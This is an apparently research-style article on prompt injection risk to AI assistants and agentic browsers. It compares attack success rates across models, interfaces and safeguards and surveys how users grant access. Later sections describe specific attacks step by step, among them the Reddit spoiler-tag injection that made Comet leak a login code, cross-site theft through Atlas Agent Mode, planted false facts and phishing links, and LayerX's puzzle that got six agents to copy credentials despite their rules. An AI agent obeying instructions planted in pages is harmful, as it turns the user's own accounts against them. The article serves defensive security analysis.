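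News reports can make a result that depends on added safeguards sound like a property of the model. The Decoder reported that attacks fail against Opus 5, a model from July, "in almost every case", and that none succeeded against browser agents across 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 shows that the zero applies to the model running in Claude Cowork with auto mode on. Without the added safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. Both results are much better than those for Opus 4.8, but the zero may not apply to a person using Opus 5 in another company's browser agent.

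Comparisons within a single interface are more reliable. If the model and the attacks stay the same, a large fall in the success rate when Anthropic turns the safeguards on is good evidence that they work against those attacks. Small changes may be due to chance. For example, with safeguards on for Mythos 5 in coding, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

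### What Gray Swan's competitions add

A fair comparison between interfaces would give the same attackers the same opportunities in each. Gray Swan's competitions come closer to this than Anthropic's own tests. In a one-week contest that Anthropic describes in its June card, expert attackers competed for prizes by trying to hijack models from several companies without knowing which model was which. There were 11 new scenarios: four in coding, four in tool use (where an agent calls outside services) and three in computer use. The Claude models ran without their product safeguards.

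Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 0.1% of attempts in coding, 0.35% in tool use and 0.07% in computer use. The corresponding rates were 0.41%, 0% and 0.07% for Opus 4.8, and 3.3%, 0.83% and 0.45% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Coding had the highest rate for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, while tool use had the highest for Sonnet 5. With only three or four scenarios per interface, one scenario that is unusually easy to attack could determine how the interfaces rank. The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 in coding is much larger than any gap between interfaces within either newer model.

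Against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, Shade succeeded in about 7% of attempts in both coding and computer use, while the human attackers in the contest succeeded in well under 1%. Shade had practised on the scenarios, but the human attackers were facing new ones. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how well prepared the attacker is, even when the model and the type of interface stay the same.

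Gray Swan also worked with AI companies and with British and American government institutes that test AI to build a benchmark from attacks in its public competitions. It keeps attacks that worked against several models and replays them against others. Anthropic reports results for Fable 5.1 on a version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0% in tool use. These figures do not include the probes, so they mostly reflect the model's training. They suggest that Fable 5.1 is most vulnerable in computer use.

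The benchmark includes other companies' models, but its overall scores do not separate those models' results by interface. In July, Anthropic reported that 15 attempts gave an attacker a 20.0% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, compared with 2.0% against Opus 5. In September, on a larger set of attacks, the most resistant model from outside Anthropic was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%. Opus 5's rate on the new set was 4.8%, more than double its July figure, probably because Gray Swan had changed the test. Gray Swan also tests other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

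Scores like these can help someone choose between models, but they are little help to a ChatGPT user deciding between a chat window and the Atlas browser, or to a Gemini user with a similar choice. Even testing each interface separately might not fully measure the difference in risk, because some products combine several. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has a browser, a terminal and connections to other services, so an instruction it reads on a web page could lead to an action through another tool. The tests also leave out a plain chat window with no tools, where many people form their first impressions of an assistant, so they cannot show how much risk a person adds by moving from that window to an agent.

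### When a safeguard switches the model

The Shade results for Fable 5.1 are almost the opposite of its benchmark results, in which coding was much safer than computer use. Anthropic found that Shade succeeded in 9.26% of coding attempts without the probes and in only 0.07% of computer use attempts. A safeguard meant for a different problem seems to explain the difference.

Fable 5.1 is the public version of a model that Anthropic also offers to approved organisations as Mythos 5.1. The public version has stricter classifiers to stop people from misusing it for biology or cyberattacks. When the cyber classifier flags a request, the product can have Opus 4.8 answer instead. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

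This suggests that a safeguard against misuse can make an assistant more vulnerable to prompt injection. Results for an earlier pair of models support that reading. In June, Anthropic reported a coding rate of 0.45% for Mythos 5, tested without the switch to an older model. In September, it reported 9.70% for Fable 5, the public version of the same model, with Opus 4.8 answering 99% of the requests.

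The evidence is imperfect because the classifier selects which requests to pass on. Attacks that look like hacking may be more likely to trigger it, so the requests that Fable 5.1 answered may have contained easier attacks. On the Gray Swan benchmark, where about half of the coding runs switched models, attacks succeeded about as often when an older model answered (0.06% of runs) as when Fable 5.1 did (0.07%). Shade had practised against earlier Claude models, which may have helped it against Opus 4.8 in particular. Ordinary coding work also probably triggers the classifier much less often than a test full of attacks.

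With the probes on, the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 in coding fell from 9.26% to 2.05%. Gray Swan then tried a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without the probes and 12.80% with them. The stronger attacker thus raised the success rate more than sixfold against the same model, interface and safeguards. Even with the probes on, it broke 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once. Anthropic considers this version a stress test and does not expect real attackers to have the same advantages.

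The model switch also mattered in the browser. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.64%) against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Older models had taken over in about 16% of attempts, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successes. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded. These figures are not directly comparable with those from June and July because Anthropic had by then cut the number of browser environments from 129 to 110. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a newer version, released since.

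Because of the switch, a person who chooses Fable 5.1 can receive some answers from Opus 4.8 without leaving the product. If they believed that one assistant means one model, they would be wrong about which model was reading the untrusted text, even though they were right about the company and the product.

### From success rates to expected hijacks

A success rate says what happens once an agent has met an attack. To estimate the number of hijacks, a user also needs to know how often that happens:

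expected hijacks = number of tasks × chance that a task meets an attack × attack success rate

Suppose someone gives a browser agent 1,000 tasks, and 1% of them involve a page with an attack, so the agent meets about ten attacks. Without added safeguards, Opus 4.8 would be hijacked about three times (10 × 0.315). With safeguards, the expected number of hijacks is 0.008 (10 × 0.0008), or one in every 125,000 tasks. The safeguards reduce the chance of at least one hijack during the 1,000 tasks from about 96% to less than 1%.

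Sonnet 5 without safeguards would be hijacked 0.093 times per 1,000 tasks, or once in about 10,800 tasks. With safeguards, the formula gives zero, but only because no attack succeeded in the test. If the true success rate were 0.23%, the upper limit from the earlier calculation, there would be one hijack in about 43,000 tasks.

The 1% is an invented figure and the weakest part of the calculation. The attack tests don't measure how often real users encounter injected instructions, and that rate probably varies a lot. An agent that reads only a company's internal pages should encounter fewer attacks than one that reads product reviews, forum posts and emails from strangers. If only one task in 100,000 involved an attack, even the unprotected Opus 4.8 would have about 0.003 expected hijacks in 1,000 tasks, fewer than the protected version has when 1% of tasks involve an attack. What an agent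 reads can therefore affect its risk as much as its safeguards do.

The success rates may not carry over to real use either. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually do not know the details of the system they are attacking and are easier to detect when they try repeatedly, which suggests that the rates in real use would be lower. But real attackers can study a popular product for months and adjust to its safeguards, which the people who wrote the browser attacks apparently could not do with auto mode.

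An average also doesn't show that attacks can affect many users at once. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it. Most users might have no trouble for a year, and then many could be affected on the same morning.

Finally, the formula gives every hijack equal weight. Anthropic found that all the successful browser attacks in its September test were in low-severity scenarios. In real use, the damage depends on what the agent can access. Three hijacks in a logged-out browser could easily do less harm than one in a browser where the user is logged in to their bank and work email.

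## What decides which interface people use and what access they give it?

Users or their employers decide which interface will read a risky page and which accounts and files the agent can reach. Beliefs about safeguards could guide these decisions, but so could convenience, price, habit, default settings and workplace rules. No study appears to have measured people's beliefs about the safeguards of different interfaces and then recorded which interface they chose. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it favours convenience and workplace rules as explanations.

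### What people feed in and what they connect

The best figures on ordinary users come from Britain. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 adults who were close to representative of the UK by age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 35.7% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini at least once a week. The results cover 906 of these regular users, of whom 601 used chatbots at work and 763 for leisure.

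| Reported behaviour | At work | In leisure time |
|---|---|---|
| Loading content the user did not create | 39.3% | 34.9% |
| Giving a chatbot access to another program | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Both of these | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Sharing sensitive information | 22% | 24% |
| Never editing sensitive details out of inputs | 18.8% | 25.8% |

At work, people most often connected office software, followed by calendars (8%) and email (6.3%). In their leisure time, 4.2% connected a code editor. Grosse and Ebert discuss attacks that make a computer run the attacker's code, but they did not ask participants whether they ran code that a chatbot had written.

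Survey respondents who had connected a program to a chatbot were more likely to load outside content than those who had not. At work, about half of those who had connected a program also loaded outside content (72 of 142), compared with 36% of those who had not (164 of 459). In leisure time, the shares were 53% and 32%. If people understood that outside content is more dangerous once a chatbot can reach other programs, those who had connected one should have been more careful about what they loaded. Heavy users probably do more of everything. Some of them may also have been safer than they look, because only 43 of the 906 relied on a single chatbot. Someone who pastes a stranger's document into one chatbot and connects their calendar to another has kept the two apart, perhaps by accident.

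More than 92% of respondents said they never gave a chatbot their bank details, passwords or passport number at work. Only 14.1% knew that they could stop the chatbot's provider from training its models on what they typed, while 76.5% were unsure and 9.4% thought they could not. This suggests that many people will leave protective settings at their defaults, although opting out of training does not itself stop an injection.

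Asking people is a reasonable way to learn what they know and roughly how common a behaviour is, but it cannot show whether any of the outside content contained an attack or whether a connection still worked. People also forget connections or never notice them. Someone who uses Copilot inside Word may not think of this as giving a chatbot access to Word. Grosse and Ebert also warn that people may share sensitive information without recognising it, for example by asking for advice about their depression, so the true figures could be higher.

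The order of the questions can also affect the answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), researchers deliberately asked participants about their privacy concerns before showing them imaginary permission requests. People who have just been thinking about privacy may well refuse access that they would grant while trying to book a train. In the British survey, the main privacy questions appeared alongside questions about behaviour, and participants had no task to finish.

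A bigger problem is that Grosse and Ebert collected the answers in June and July 2024, before agentic browsers were widely available. The figures are best read as a baseline from a time when most people used a chat window and connecting a program took some effort.

### Who lets an agent act in the browser

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) records how people used Comet, an agentic browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can control web pages and act through connected apps such as email. The study analysed hundreds of millions of queries from Comet's first 15 weeks, between July and October 2025. All but one of its authors worked at Perplexity.

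At first, Perplexity mainly offered Comet to people who paid $200 a month, along with some from a waiting list. It added the $20 tier in August, students in September and everyone else on 2 October. About 60% of the people who used the agent started after that, in the last three weeks of the study. But people who got access in July made, on average, nine times as many agent requests as those who got it in October.

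People who worked in digital technology made up 26.4% of Comet's users and 27.7% of those who tried the agent. This group includes software engineers, who are more likely than most people to have heard of prompt injection, and there is no sign that the risk deterred them. But the comparison covers only people who had already installed Comet, so it excludes any engineers who refused to use it.

Account management (registering, logging in and changing settings) made up 7% of agent requests, and social media and messaging made up another 7%. Other users asked the agent to sort their email or contact people on professional networks. Much of this is hard to do while logged out. Looking for products or summarising research often needs no login, but people may do these tasks while logged in anyway because their browser already is.

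Nobody seems to have published figures on how often people run agentic browsers logged in versus logged out. The Comet data would be a poor guide because, to protect privacy, Yang and colleagues left out incognito queries and users who had opted out of letting Perplexity keep their data for training. This removed some of the people most likely to have thought about what they were sharing.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, needs wider access than a browser. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that it needs the user's account credentials, local files and third-party plugins, and that more than 360,000 people had starred it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, by May 2026. The paper attributes this rapid adoption to convenience and easy setup. That is plausible, but a star is only a bookmark and does not show which accounts anyone connected.

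Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about coding agents and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 58.9% said they would never grant access to email or other personal information, and 61.7% said the same about sensitive data. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. Limiting an agent to read-only access is a good way to prevent accidental deletions but a weaker defence against prompt injection, which usually begins when an agent reads something.

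These refusals are hard to compare with the Comet records because the people and tools were different. People can also change their minds once an agent becomes useful. In Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a journalist who had covered cybersecurity for years describes being wary of giving agents access to files, browser and apps. Within about a month, the journalist had agents filing expenses, sorting email and making hair appointments. This is one person's account, but the journalist clearly knew about the risk and granted the access anyway.

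### Personal assistants at work

Many employees can choose between an assistant their employer provides and one they already use at home. A global study of 48,000 people, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), found that 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. They more often used free public tools (70%) than tools from their employer (42%), and 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.

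Estimates of unapproved use vary widely, mainly because they count different things. *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that almost one in ten of the 25,000 British workers surveyed by the consultancy Deloitte in 2026 had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that 31% of workers in the same survey used AI without their employer's knowledge. Microsoft reported that 71% of British employees had used unapproved consumer tools, but it sells the approved alternative. These measures differ because an employer may have no objection to a tool it doesn't know about, and many employers have never said which tools they approve.

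A little evidence comes from observing what people do rather than asking them. Claims Journal reports that Cyberhaven, a security company that tracks the movement of data inside hundreds of businesses, found that a third of employees used AI through personal accounts. Almost 40% of AI interactions involved sensitive data. Cyberhaven, too, has a commercial interest in the problem, but it measured behaviour directly.

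Unapproved assistants increase the risk of leaking company data, since a consumer account may allow the provider to train on whatever an employee pastes in. They don't necessarily expose people to more prompt injection. An approved agent with standing access to the company's email gives an attacker much more to use than a personal chatbot on a phone with no connection to work systems, even if the agent has better safeguards. A ban on personal assistants could therefore reduce leaks and still increase the number of agents worth hijacking.

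### Six explanations

Each of the main explanations for these choices predicts something different.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about safeguards | People who think that interfaces differ choose the one they think is better protected |
| Convenience | People choose whatever takes the least work, even when it worries them |
| Defaults | People keep the settings and tools they start with |
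| Price | Use jumps when an interface becomes free |
| Habit | People take the assistant they know into new settings |
| Workplace rules | People use and connect what their employer allows |

There is some evidence that beliefs about safeguards may affect what access people give. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 55.1% said they were more likely to grant permission when safeguards limited risky actions, and 57.0% when they trusted the tool or its vendor. Two of the interviews come close to describing a choice of interface. One practitioner felt more comfortable with models hosted on the company's own infrastructure, and another felt that open-source frameworks gave them more control over permissions and data than Claude Code did. Both were thinking about control and where their data went, so their preferences are little evidence of how they viewed the risk of injected instructions.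 Trust in a vendor is also not a reliable measure of a tool's safeguards. In the hotel-booking interviews, for example, some people extended their trust in Google to Gemini.

People may also use unapproved tools because they see nothing wrong with them. IT Pro's *Workers are using generative AI tools on the sly* reports a 2024 Deloitte survey in which 40% of respondents thought their colleagues used such tools because they saw no risk. Another 31% thought employees doubted the company could check, a reason unrelated to safeguards. In both cases, respondents were guessing at other people's reasons.

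Many people who see a risk carry on anyway, which is a problem for this explanation. TechRound reports a poll by the staffing company SThree in which 81% of British technology workers said they understood the dangers of unapproved AI tools and 50% used such tools every week, so at least 31% did both. Asked about their reasons, 39% said they depended on the tools to speed up their work, and 17% said they would struggle to meet deadlines without them. Beliefs could still explain this behaviour, because "understanding the dangers" is vague. The poll can't rule out that these workers may think the approved tool is just as dangerous, in which case switching would gain them nothing.

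The most direct comparison of benefits and worries comes from Du (2026), in *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*. Du asked 436 OpenClaw users to rate statements about the agent on a five-point scale and fitted a statistical model to the answers. In the model, perceptions feed either a favourable attitude or distrust, which then raises or lowers the intention to keep using OpenClaw. The coefficients are standardised, so they can be compared, and multiplying along a path gives its indirect effect:

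advantage over other tools → attitude → intention: 0.32 × 0.49 ≈ 0.16

perceived risk → distrust → intention: 0.28 × (−0.22) ≈ −0.06

On these figures, believing that OpenClaw was more useful than the alternatives had about two and a half times the effect of believing that it was risky. This suggests that convenience matters more than caution, but Du surveyed only people who had used OpenClaw, which skews the result by leaving out anyone whose fears had kept them away. The survey also measured intentions at a single point in time, so users who already liked OpenClaw may have rated its advantages more highly for that reason. None of the questions concerned safeguards.

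*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) quotes an OpenClaw user who found a managed service more convenient than running the agent themselves. They switched "and my weekends came back". Another user asked why OpenClaw "feels dumber than Claude even though it uses Claude". This person had noticed that the same model can behave differently in another product, but the difference they noticed was in the quality of the work, which users can see for themselves.

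The best evidence on access concerns workplace rules. Grosse and Ebert tested what predicted whether people had connected a program to a chatbot at work. Only permission to use chatbots there was statistically significant, with an odds ratio of about 1.5; concern about security and privacy was not. Concern about the chatbot did predict how often people edited sensitive details out of what they typed at work. Worried people seem to be careful about what they type, but they don't necessarily avoid connecting programs. The statistical model explained very little of the variation, though, and people with permission also tended to rate their own skills more highly, so permission may not be the cause.

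Employers' rules can also lead people to use a different interface. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom depended on AI to keep up with sighted colleagues. Three interviewees got around their employers' restrictions by using AI on a personal laptop. Gloucestershire Police dismissed an employee who had used personal accounts to get around blocked sites. These people switched interfaces because their employers had blocked the ones they wanted, and their beliefs about safeguards may not have changed.

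Habit and price probably explain much of the rest. When Microsoft asked British employees why they used unapproved assistants, 41% said they were used to them in their personal lives, and 28% said their company provided no approved option. Only 29% were concerned about the security of their organisation's IT systems. Habit also shows up outside work. In a survey of 3,497 American adults, 48.2% of ChatGPT's heaviest users had its smartphone app, compared with 37.1% of light users, according to PYMNTS's *For Millions of Consumers, Using AI has Become Routine* (2026). But installing the app may make people use ChatGPT more, so it is unclear which comes first.

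The rush of new users when Comet opened to everyone is consistent with price driving adoption, although publicity and simple availability would have had the same effect. Woollacott reports that in Deloitte's British survey, 46% used free tools at work and 34% used outside tools that their employer paid for. Price isn't the only factor, because 17% paid for a tool themselves, spending £958 million in total, when they could have used a free one. The pattern is similar, on a smaller scale, in Ireland, where IFSC.ie reports that 65% of employees in a Deloitte survey used free outside tools at work or paid for their own.

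Defaults are the least tested of the six. The low awareness of opt-outs suggests that defaults matter, but a proper test would give similar people different starting settings, such as an agent that begins logged out for half of them, and count how many change the setting. A browser company could run this test cheaply.

Convenience seems to influence people's choice of assistant most, though workplace rules strongly limit which ones they can choose and connect. Beliefs about safeguards seem to matter more when people decide how much access to give, but the evidence for this is mostly what professionals say they would do.

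### Two people looking for a holiday let

Maya and Tom have used the same assistant in a chat window for a year. Each now wants to read some holiday listings, find a free weekend in their calendar and email a property's owner. Maya thinks the assistant protects her equally well wherever she uses it, while Tom thinks the protection depends on the product.

Maya and Tom make the same choices until the assistant needs to open web pages. Maya installs a browser agent from a small company because a friend likes it. It runs on the model she already knows, so she sees no reason to look further, and she gives it the whole job while logged in to her email and calendar. Tom looks for a browser agent whose maker describes its protections against injected instructions. He has it read the listings while logged out, then checks his calendar and writes the email himself, which takes ten minutes longer.

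If one of the listings contains an instruction to forward the latest email, Maya's agent could carry it out. Tom's couldn't, because it has no access to an inbox, though the attacker might still distort its summary.

Tom has taken two precautions, and one gives more protection for the effort than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 1,000 meets an attack, and that both agents run on Claude Opus 4.8, with the attack success rates from Anthropic's browser tests (31.5% without added safeguards, 0.08% with them). If Maya's agent has no safeguards of its own, an attacker would hijack it about once in 3,200 tasks. Switching to the protected product would reduce that to once in 1.25 million, with little or no time lost.

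Logging out and doing the rest by hand takes much more time. At ten minutes a task, someone using the protected agent would spend more than 200,000 hours to prevent a single hijack. Someone using the unprotected agent would spend about 530 hours, which might be worth it if their bank password can be reset through their inbox. Tom's caution would be more worthwhile than estimated here if attackers adapted to the safeguards.

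Tom's belief helps him most when he chooses the product, which is also when it is hardest to use. He knows that protections differ but not which product has the better ones, and he may find nothing published about either. Maya's belief is wrong, but she would probably have used the protected agent and been almost as safe as Tom if her employer had approved only that one, or if it had come with her laptop.

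## Which mistaken beliefs do attacks take advantage of?

Maya was wrong about how products differ, but many attacks depend on simpler beliefs that people formed over years of using ordinary browsers. Most of these beliefs were true, or nearly true, until the software could act for its user. Security researchers staged the best-documented attacks with their own accounts and test pages. These attacks provide evidence about how the choice of interface affects exposure, but not about how many people hold the beliefs.

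### "A summary is only reading"

Someone who asks for a summary of a page usually expects the assistant to read it and change nothing. This was a reasonable expectation with older software. The University of Washington quotes the computer scientist Franziska Roesner, who recalls having to be very careful about which sites to visit in the 1990s. She thinks browsers have since improved so much that "you can safely visit just about any website". A chatbot without tools is similarly safe, because the worst it can do with a malicious page is write a misleading summary.

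In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack on an assistant with more access. They work for Brave, a browser company that was developing its own agent and so competes with Perplexity. In July 2025, they tested Perplexity's Comet browser on a Reddit page where one comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until the reader clicks on it. After the user clicked the button to summarise the page, the assistant did the rest without any further action from the user. It looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment. Anyone who saw the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account.

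This attack required the browser to be logged in to Gmail already. It also relied on Comet passing the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request, which Comet did at the time. The attacker didn't need to control the website, since anyone can post a comment on Reddit. The usual advice to avoid suspicious sites therefore wouldn't have helped.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reports similar results from several browsers. The company does not name them because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. In one test, the attacker sent the user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of their latest message, the agent leaked the names of contacts or snippets of other conversations. In another, asking for a summary of a web page silently logged the user in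 to the attacker's account. A user who thought the account was their own might then enter private information there.

### "One website can't touch another"

People often have their bank open in one tab while they look at something less trustworthy in another. Ordinary browsers make this safe with the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. A page's origin is the combination of its scheme (such as http or https), its host name and its port, a number that identifies a service on the server. When a script on one page tries to read data from another, the browser allows it only if all three match:

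(scheme, host, port) of the script's page = (scheme, host, port) of the page with the data

The http and https versions of a page have different origins, and so do an email site and an advert it loads from another company's server. The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it lets users copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another, because that is their own decision.

An agent can move data between sites as a person does, by reading one page, keeping the contents in its conversation history and typing them into another page. No script crosses the boundary between the sites. If text on the second page causes the agent to do this, the effect is the same as that of the script the same-origin policy was meant to stop. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, conclude that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance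 to prompt injection. Google likewise warns that a hijacked agent with unrestricted access could effectively bypass the isolation between sites in its Chrome browser.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers in January and February 2026, using web pages about a fictional Alice. The outer page stated that Alice liked cats, and an embedded page from another site stated that she liked horses. An agent that mentioned horses must have read the embedded page. They also asked each agent to type into a page, and then told it to follow any instructions on a page.

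| Interface | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page for the user | Follows instructions on a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Firefox | No | No | No | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT in Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT in Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
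| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Leo in Brave | No | With permission | No | No |

The two Claude rows show how much the interface matters. In Firefox, Claude receives a page's text only when the user presses a button, and the user can see exactly what Firefox sends. The Chrome extension can read embedded pages, run its own code in them and read a password that appears on screen as dots. A user who is used to Claude in Firefox and then installs the extension gives a familiar assistant far more power. Switching on Agent Mode in Atlas makes a similar difference within the same browser.

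Roesner and Kohlbrenner then carried out a cross-site theft against Atlas in Agent Mode. The user opens the attacker's page, which embeds a page from another site, and asks for a summary. Hidden instructions tell the agent to include the embedded page in the summary and enter it into a form that submits itself to the attacker. The attack also worked in the other direction, with the embedded page stealing from the page around it. This second version is more worrying because modern sites and browsers usually keep private information out of embedded pages, but a page full of private information, such as an inbox, may well carry an embedded advert.

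The researchers found the conditions for the same theft in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, but did not find an injection that worked in any of them. OpenAI declined their report on Atlas because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The researchers had used a simplified injection because they were testing what a hijacked agent could reach. Their result is good evidence that stolen data could cross between sites in Atlas, but it doesn't show how often a real attacker would succeed.

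Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise users that Brave, Edge and Firefox are safer, and that Atlas, Comet and Chrome with Gemini are riskier. They give their strongest warning about Claude for Chrome. (Microsoft, which makes Edge, supported the research with gifts.) This ranking reflects what the agents can do, and a ranking by resistance to attack might differ. For example, when the researchers told the agents to obey a page, Claude for Chrome refused and Atlas in Agent Mode complied.

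*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such thefts succeed. The tests used imitations of real sites. The agent first does a task on a page with private information, such as a bank or pharmacy account, and then moves to a page where an attacker has planted instructions to reveal that information. An attack counted as successful only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

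The attacks succeeded in 99 of 150 runs (66%) in Atlas. In Comet, they succeeded in between 61% and 67% of runs, depending on whether the browser used a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. With so few runs, differences this small may be due to chance, so a Comet user who changed the model would have had no good reason to feel safer. On imitation Google Forms pages, the attacks succeeded in 116 of 120 runs across the two browsers. The attacker controls the whole page in these cases, and an agent normally types personal details into forms.

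When both ran GPT-5.4, the open-source agent SeeAct leaked bank details into a Reddit page in 86% of runs, and the open-source browser BrowserOS did so in 27%. BrowserOS's system prompt warns the agent about prompt injection, which may explain some of the gap. But on the form pages, BrowserOS leaked the bank details in every run and SeeAct in 93%. A product's extra protection may therefore help against a stranger's comment but not against a page that the attacker owns.

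These rates are far higher than the ones Anthropic reports for its own browser products. The products, attacks and definitions of success were all different, so the results don't contradict each other.

Data can also cross between sites without an attack. Wang, Chen and colleagues asked BrowserOS to summarise a page that had another site's page embedded in it, and to write the summary in a text box on the outer page. BrowserOS copied private data from the embedded page in every run. They saw no such leaks when it visited the two pages separately and neither contained an attack.

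### "It runs on my own computer, so it's safe"

Users who run a model locally do not have to send their files to another company, but they are mistaken if they assume that the model is also safe from malicious instructions in the material it reads.

Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* compares two products that Brave tested in 2026. One was Tabstack, a Mozilla cloud service that lets AI agents browse the web. Brave asked it to summarise a page that contained invisible instructions. Tabstack instead went to a form on the attacker's site, filled in the conversation history and submitted it without asking for confirmation.

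Cotypist is an autocomplete tool for Macs that runs entirely on the user's computer and suggests the next few words in any application. Instructions inside a local document changed its suggestions, so that it suggested "banana" while someone was typing about the weather in London. It could also suggest the user's login details in the middle of a sentence.

The local tool, Cotypist, was vulnerable too, but the likely harm was much smaller because it cannot send anything by itself and inserts a suggestion only if the user presses a key to accept it. Cotypist differs from Tabstack in what it can do as well as where it runs, so the comparison can't show how much the location matters. Someone who concluded from it that local software is safer would be partly right, but for the wrong reason. To measure the effect of location, researchers would have to give the same model the same tools in both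 places. Brave notes that local models are usually less powerful, and thinks this makes them more likely to mistake planted instructions for genuine ones.

Autocomplete is unusually harmless for local software. An agent such as OpenClaw can also run on a person's own machine, but it has much wider access, so a hijack could do more damage than Tabstack did in Brave's test.

### "If it's in the assistant's window, the assistant wrote it"

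Text in a program's own window used to come from the program, or from someone the program clearly named. People assume the same of assistants, as most participants in the Alexa survey did when they heard the fake Wi-Fi message. An attacker can exploit this assumption by faking the window or by getting their own words into the real one.

SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* shows how an attacker can fake the sidebar where many agentic browsers display their assistant. SquareX, which sells browser security software, built a harmless-looking browser extension that draws a copy of the sidebar over the real one. According to TechRadar, the extension needs few permissions, intercepts what the user types, and returns harmful instructions that look like normal answers. CyberInsider reports that these instructions could lead the user to a phishing page or help the attacker take over the device.

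SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers at Risk* reports that SquareX demonstrated the attack on Comet and Atlas and found it was also possible in Brave, Edge and Firefox. These five browsers include all three that the Washington researchers considered safer. Those three browsers' restrictions on the agent make no difference, because the real assistant never receives the question. For the same reason, a fake sidebar isn't prompt injection. The attack requires a malicious extension that the user has installed, so the best protection is to be careful about extensions.

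Planting text in a real assistant's answer requires less from the victim. Trail of Bits used a PDF and a text file on GitHub to make agents claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, or recommend an invented company that could supposedly cut the cost of training AI a hundredfold. The text file also contained an instruction to describe it as a document about butterflies if the user asked for a summary, so a careful user who checked the file that way before relying on it would have seen nothing wrong.

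The planted text can include links. The blogger finleystirk got Atlas to promote phishing links with what the blog describes as a few well-placed sentences. This was one person's test, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack would work. A person who would ignore a link in a stranger's comment may click it when their assistant recommends it.

Assistants can also retain false information from a page and repeat it later. After Roesner and Kohlbrenner had finished most of their tests, they asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it listed seven, drawing on earlier chats and pages. They describe how a phishing site could use this. The assistant reads a fake bank page with a false phone number, perhaps recognising at the time that the page is fake. Weeks later, the user asks for the bank's number and gets the false one. The example is hypothetical, but they observed the mixing of sources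 it depends on in several browsers. The attack doesn't require a hidden instruction, only a false statement that the assistant later repeats without its source.

Using a chatbot with no tools offers little protection against planted text, because the chatbot can still repeat a malicious link. Users are safer if they treat everything in a summary as coming from the page and look up phone numbers and login pages separately.

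### A puzzle that worked on six browsers

Users may also count on an assistant to refuse anything obviously wrong, because in their experience chatbots normally refuse requests such as help with stealing passwords. LayerX, another browser security company, looked for a way around such refusals. It reasoned that an assistant follows its rules because it treats its situation as real, and might drop them if a web page led it to treat the situation as a game.

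Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, describes the test, which LayerX named BioShocking, after the video game. The agent opens a page with a puzzle that rewards wrong answers, such as two plus two equals five. Once the agent has accepted that wrong answers win, the page directs it to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirects to the user's private work files on GitHub, and the agent copies login details from them. LayerX tried the attack on Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension and three smaller products (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma). It worked on all six, and none of the agents flagged the theft as a breach of its rules.

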